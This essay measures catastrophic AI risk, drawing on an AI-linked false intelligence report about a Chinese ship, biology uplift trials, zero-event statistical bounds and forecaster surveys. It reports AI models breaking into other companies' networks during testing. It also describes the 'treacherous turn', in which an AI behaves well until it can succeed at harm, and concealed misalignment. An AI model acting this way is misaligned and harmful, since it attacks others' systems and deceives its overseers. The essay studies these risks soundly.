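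Something close to this happened in the spring of 2026, during the war with Iran. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported for CNN, in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, that an intelligence report had circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Armed troops were planning to board the ship and military aircraft were in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials called off the operation after determining that a chatbot used by an analyst had misidentified the cargo. One of CNN's anonymous sources said the report "almost started a war", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

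That may overstate it. In 1993 the United States wrongly accused a Chinese freighter, the *Yinhe*, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American forces tracked the ship for weeks until inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but the dispute stayed diplomatic. False intelligence about Chinese cargo occurred before chatbots existed, and a boarding is far from certain to lead to war, though the chance was presumably higher in 2026, with a war already under way in the region.

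The incident matters more as a sign of how often such errors could occur. In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued a strategy to give three million military and civilian staff access to leading AI models. The Jerusalem Post reports complaints from officials that different parts of the government use different tools under different safety standards. If analysts wrote ten times as many reports with AI and the error rate stayed the same, there would be ten times as many false alarms to catch.

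### What AI adds for small groups

In the planning model of terrorism, the tail exponent α depends on how quickly plotters' capacity to kill grows as they plan, relative to how often their plots fail. If AI made that capacity grow 10% faster, α for attacks with at least ten deaths would fall from 2.4 to 2.27. An attack of that size would then be about twice as likely to be as deadly as the one on New York in 2001.

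Researchers could detect such a shift in the terrorism record within a working lifetime. The test would again need about 1,900 events in each period. At the 2007 rate, it would take about 13 years for that many attacks with ten or more deaths to occur. Attacks have since become rarer, so it would now take longer.

The greater fear is that AI will help someone make a biological weapon. That would be a new kind of event, and α for bombings and shootings would not reflect it. Researchers have therefore tried to directly measure "uplift", which is how much better people do at a dangerous task with AI than with other resources, such as the internet.

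*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public laboratory trial. The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience and gave half of them AI models and internet access, and the other half only internet access. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without guidance on tasks that model the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed the three core tasks, which four of 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of 76 without it (6.6%).

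Nine successes are too few to show whether AI raised or lowered the success rate. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. People with AI had higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks after the fact and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

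AI helps much more with work done entirely on a computer. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The novices with AI also beat experts on three of the four sets of tasks where experts had been tested. The models often did even better alone, which suggests that the novices were holding them back.

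The laboratory trial tested models from mid-2025, and current ones are considerably stronger. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed, but cites a finding that leading models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus from synthetic DNA. In August, the AI company Anthropic wrote in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* that its model could give a malicious actor "significant uplift". Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for the next version judges that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judges, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one.

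These are a developer's judgements of its own model before safeguards are applied. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company sells its newest model, released in November, in two forms. Anyone can use the form with strong biology safeguards, but organisations must apply to use the other. For this route, the number of people who can use a capability matters as much as the capability itself.

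Some developers measure only what a new model adds to those already available. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial that compared an early version of the company's model with the existing Chinese model Kimi K3. Novices used one or the other to plan how to reconstruct a virus, and an expert scored the plans. The trial involved no laboratory work, and the result was not statistically significant. This kind of comparison makes sense for deciding whether to release one model, but ten successive models could each add little to the one before and together add a great deal.

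The risk from uplift also depends on how often people attempt attacks. The records that Millett and Snyder-Beattie used contain one deadly bioterrorism incident in 43 years. Applying the 1.4-fold estimate to that rate gives one every 30 years, but this calculation leaves out how many people each attack would kill. For a contagious disease, past epidemics may be a better guide to the death toll than past attacks. Cirillo and Taleb found in 2020 that the tail of epidemic death tolls, like that of war death tolls, is so heavy that it implies an infinite mean.

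### Zero events in how many years?

Some automated systems have killed people, though never on the scale of a war. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the planes' noses down and 346 people died. That software followed fixed rules, so many people would not call it AI. In 2024 American regulators linked at least 13 fatal crashes to drivers' misuse of Tesla's Autopilot. A tail fitted to accidents like these would describe the risk from planes and cars, not from a system that could act against people deliberately and in many places at once.

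No AI system has caused mass death so far, but we can still estimate how high the risk could be. Suppose the chance of such an event is p every year. The chance of seeing none in n years is (1 − p)^n, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. So 3/n is a 95% upper bound on the yearly risk.

| Start of the record | Years without an event | 95% upper bound on the yearly risk | Laplace's estimate |
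|---|---|---|---|
| 1956, the workshop that gave AI its name | 70 | 4% | 1.4% |
| 2022, the release of ChatGPT | 4 | 53% | 17% |

The approximation 3/n is too rough for only four years of data, so the table uses the exact solution. The last column uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a single estimate, 1/(n + 2), instead of a bound. Both results depend mostly on when the record starts, and there is no agreed date. It would take about 300 years without such a catastrophe to rule out a yearly risk of 1%.

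The bound also assumes that the risk stays constant, which is hard to believe while AI is improving so quickly. If the risk instead doubles every year, all past years combined carried only about as much risk as this year alone, so the record is equivalent to two years at the present level of risk, however far back it goes. The upper bound becomes 1.5 expected catastrophes a year, which rules out almost nothing. If the danger begins only at a level of capability that no system has reached, the record contains no relevant years.

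The worst cases raise two further problems. An AI system that intended harm might behave well until it was strong enough to succeed, so its past behavior might give no warning. The philosopher Nick Bostrom called this possibility the "treacherous turn". Also, the data will always show zero human extinctions, because nobody would be left to record one.

Developers therefore assess this risk by argument. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rests its assessment on several claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment (models pursuing aims their developers did not intend) is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low".

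The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests. Biddle (2026) notes in *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War* that OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed cases in which their models unexpectedly broke into other companies' networks during testing. A count of deaths would not include such incidents.

### What forecasters expect

The most detailed forecasts come from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 80 experts on various threats and 89 superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. They estimated the chances, by 2100, of human extinction and of a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. The table gives median estimates, and the experts in each row specialise in that threat.

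| Cause | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | 4% | 8% | 0.07% | 0.55% |
| Engineered diseases | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |
| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |

Both groups in effect gave AI a fatter tail than nuclear weapons. The experts' median forecasts imply that about a quarter of AI catastrophes would end in extinction, compared with about 7% of nuclear ones. The superforecasters' shares are 18% and 2%. These shares are crude because they come from dividing one median by another. The experts' share for AI is close to the 30% that Clauset's power law implies for wars, so the experts came close to assuming that nothing slows an AI catastrophe once it is large. Superforecasters expected nuclear weapons to cause more catastrophes than AI but far fewer extinctions.

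The two groups debated for months, but their views barely converged. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023, the median estimate of the chance of human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question. In September 2026, after a colleague resigned in protest, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone at over 10%. The Straits Times reported that his estimate covered only the next decade.

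If the risk is spread evenly over the years, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by AI comes to about 0.005% a year, the experts' to 0.04%, and Hubinger's estimate to at least 1%, more than 200 times the superforecasters'. For comparison, the power law for wars gives about a 0.017% chance a year of an extinction-level war. Seventy years without an AI catastrophe are compatible with all three AI estimates.

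Hubinger's estimate is consistent with the "low" rating from Hubinger's employer because the company assessed existing models, while Hubinger included models that might exist within ten years.

### Does AI belong with past technologies?

Much of this spread comes from disagreement about the reference class, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to get a starting rate.

There are good arguments for starting from history. Clauset could detect no change in the record of interstate wars across nearly two centuries of new weapons, perhaps because armies and governments adapted. Many people have predicted that a new technology would end civilisation, and so far all have been wrong. Detailed disaster scenarios also tend to seem more probable than they are, since each added step is one more thing that might not happen.

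The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will spread through society over decades, as electricity did, which leaves time to adapt. They had earlier argued that forecasts of extinction by AI are too unreliable to guide policy, because there are no similar past events to calibrate them against. Biddle, a journalist, similarly complains that accounts of how a language model could end humanity remain vague, while the false report about the Chinese ship was a specific, real result of people using AI carelessly.

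One argument against applying historical rates to AI catastrophes is that people ended every war in the record, because they ran out of soldiers, their governments fell, or they judged that a settlement was better than fighting on. The limits that researchers have proposed for very large wars, such as strikes, mutinies and the difficulty of commanding many fronts, are also all limits on humans. An AI system that could copy itself and act without soldiers or voters might face none of them. The record can therefore be used to estimate the growth model's stopping rate only for conflicts between people.

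Historical rates have also misled forecasters about progress in AI. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. This is a reason to distrust forecasts of slow progress, including the experts'. It is weaker evidence about danger, because a system can be very good at mathematics without being harmful.

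Starting from the historical record lowers an estimate of AI risk but does not determine it. Suppose someone puts 90% weight on the war record's rate of about 0.017% a year, and 10% on the view that AI is outside the reference class and carries a yearly risk of 1%. The weighted average is about 0.12% a year, and nearly nine-tenths of it comes from the second view. Doubling or halving the historical rate would hardly change the average, so further work on the exponent of past wars would affect this person's estimate much less than evidence about whether the second view deserves 1%, 10% or 50% of the weight.

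The weight that history deserves also differs between the routes, and is greatest for wars in which AI is one more tool. For attacks by small groups, the past is a fair guide to how many people want to kill on a large scale, but a poor guide to what they will be able to do. For AI systems acting on their own, the argument from history is only a general suspicion of predicted disasters, which is reasonable but can't be quantified using past death tolls.

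### What could be measured sooner than deaths

A change in war would be detectable much sooner from how fast wars escalate than from their sizes. In the random-growth model, making every yearly rise and fall in deaths 10% larger on a logarithmic scale lowers the survival exponent from 0.53 to 0.48, the same shift as in the worked example. If the sizes of those rises and falls follow the power-law tails that Clauset and colleagues found, detecting the 10% difference would take about 1,600 yearly changes from before it and another 1,600 from after. Their data contain 1,512 from 63 years of civil and interstate wars, so each period would need to last about 65 years, compared with 6,700 years when using war sizes.

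Pooling the two kinds of war is defensible because Clauset and colleagues found no significant difference in escalation factor between them, though the interstate sample was small. Monthly death counts could shorten the wait further, but by less than a factor of twelve, because the months of one war tend to be similar. Researchers would also need to record which armies used AI and for what, and armies are unlikely to publish that. Armies could learn from their own logs within a year or two whether the time from a first report to an order to strike is shrinking, and how often a human overrules the AI.

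Access to dangerous capabilities is the easiest of these things to measure, because researchers can run experiments. In Hong and colleagues' trial, nine of 153 people succeeded, which was too few to distinguish a doubling of the completion rate from no effect. A trial with about 640 people would have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling, and the laboratory work would still take eight weeks. Keeping up with new models is harder. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory work in August 2025 and published in February 2026, by which time developers had replaced the models tested in the trial. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for more capable models.

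Near misses accumulate faster than disasters. If false alarms like the one about the Chinese ship doubled from one period to the next, researchers could probably detect the increase with about 23 in the first period and 46 in the second. They would not need to know each alarm's chance of starting a war, as long as that chance stayed roughly the same. The same arithmetic applies to break-ins by AI agents during tests.

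But someone has to count near misses consistently. The public learned of the Chinese ship months later, from four anonymous sources, and nobody outside the military knows whether it was the only such case that spring. Airlines and their regulators have collected reports of near misses for decades, partly by promising not to punish people who file them. If armies and AI developers adopted a similar system, the number of recorded near misses would jump in the system's first years even if nothing had become more dangerous.
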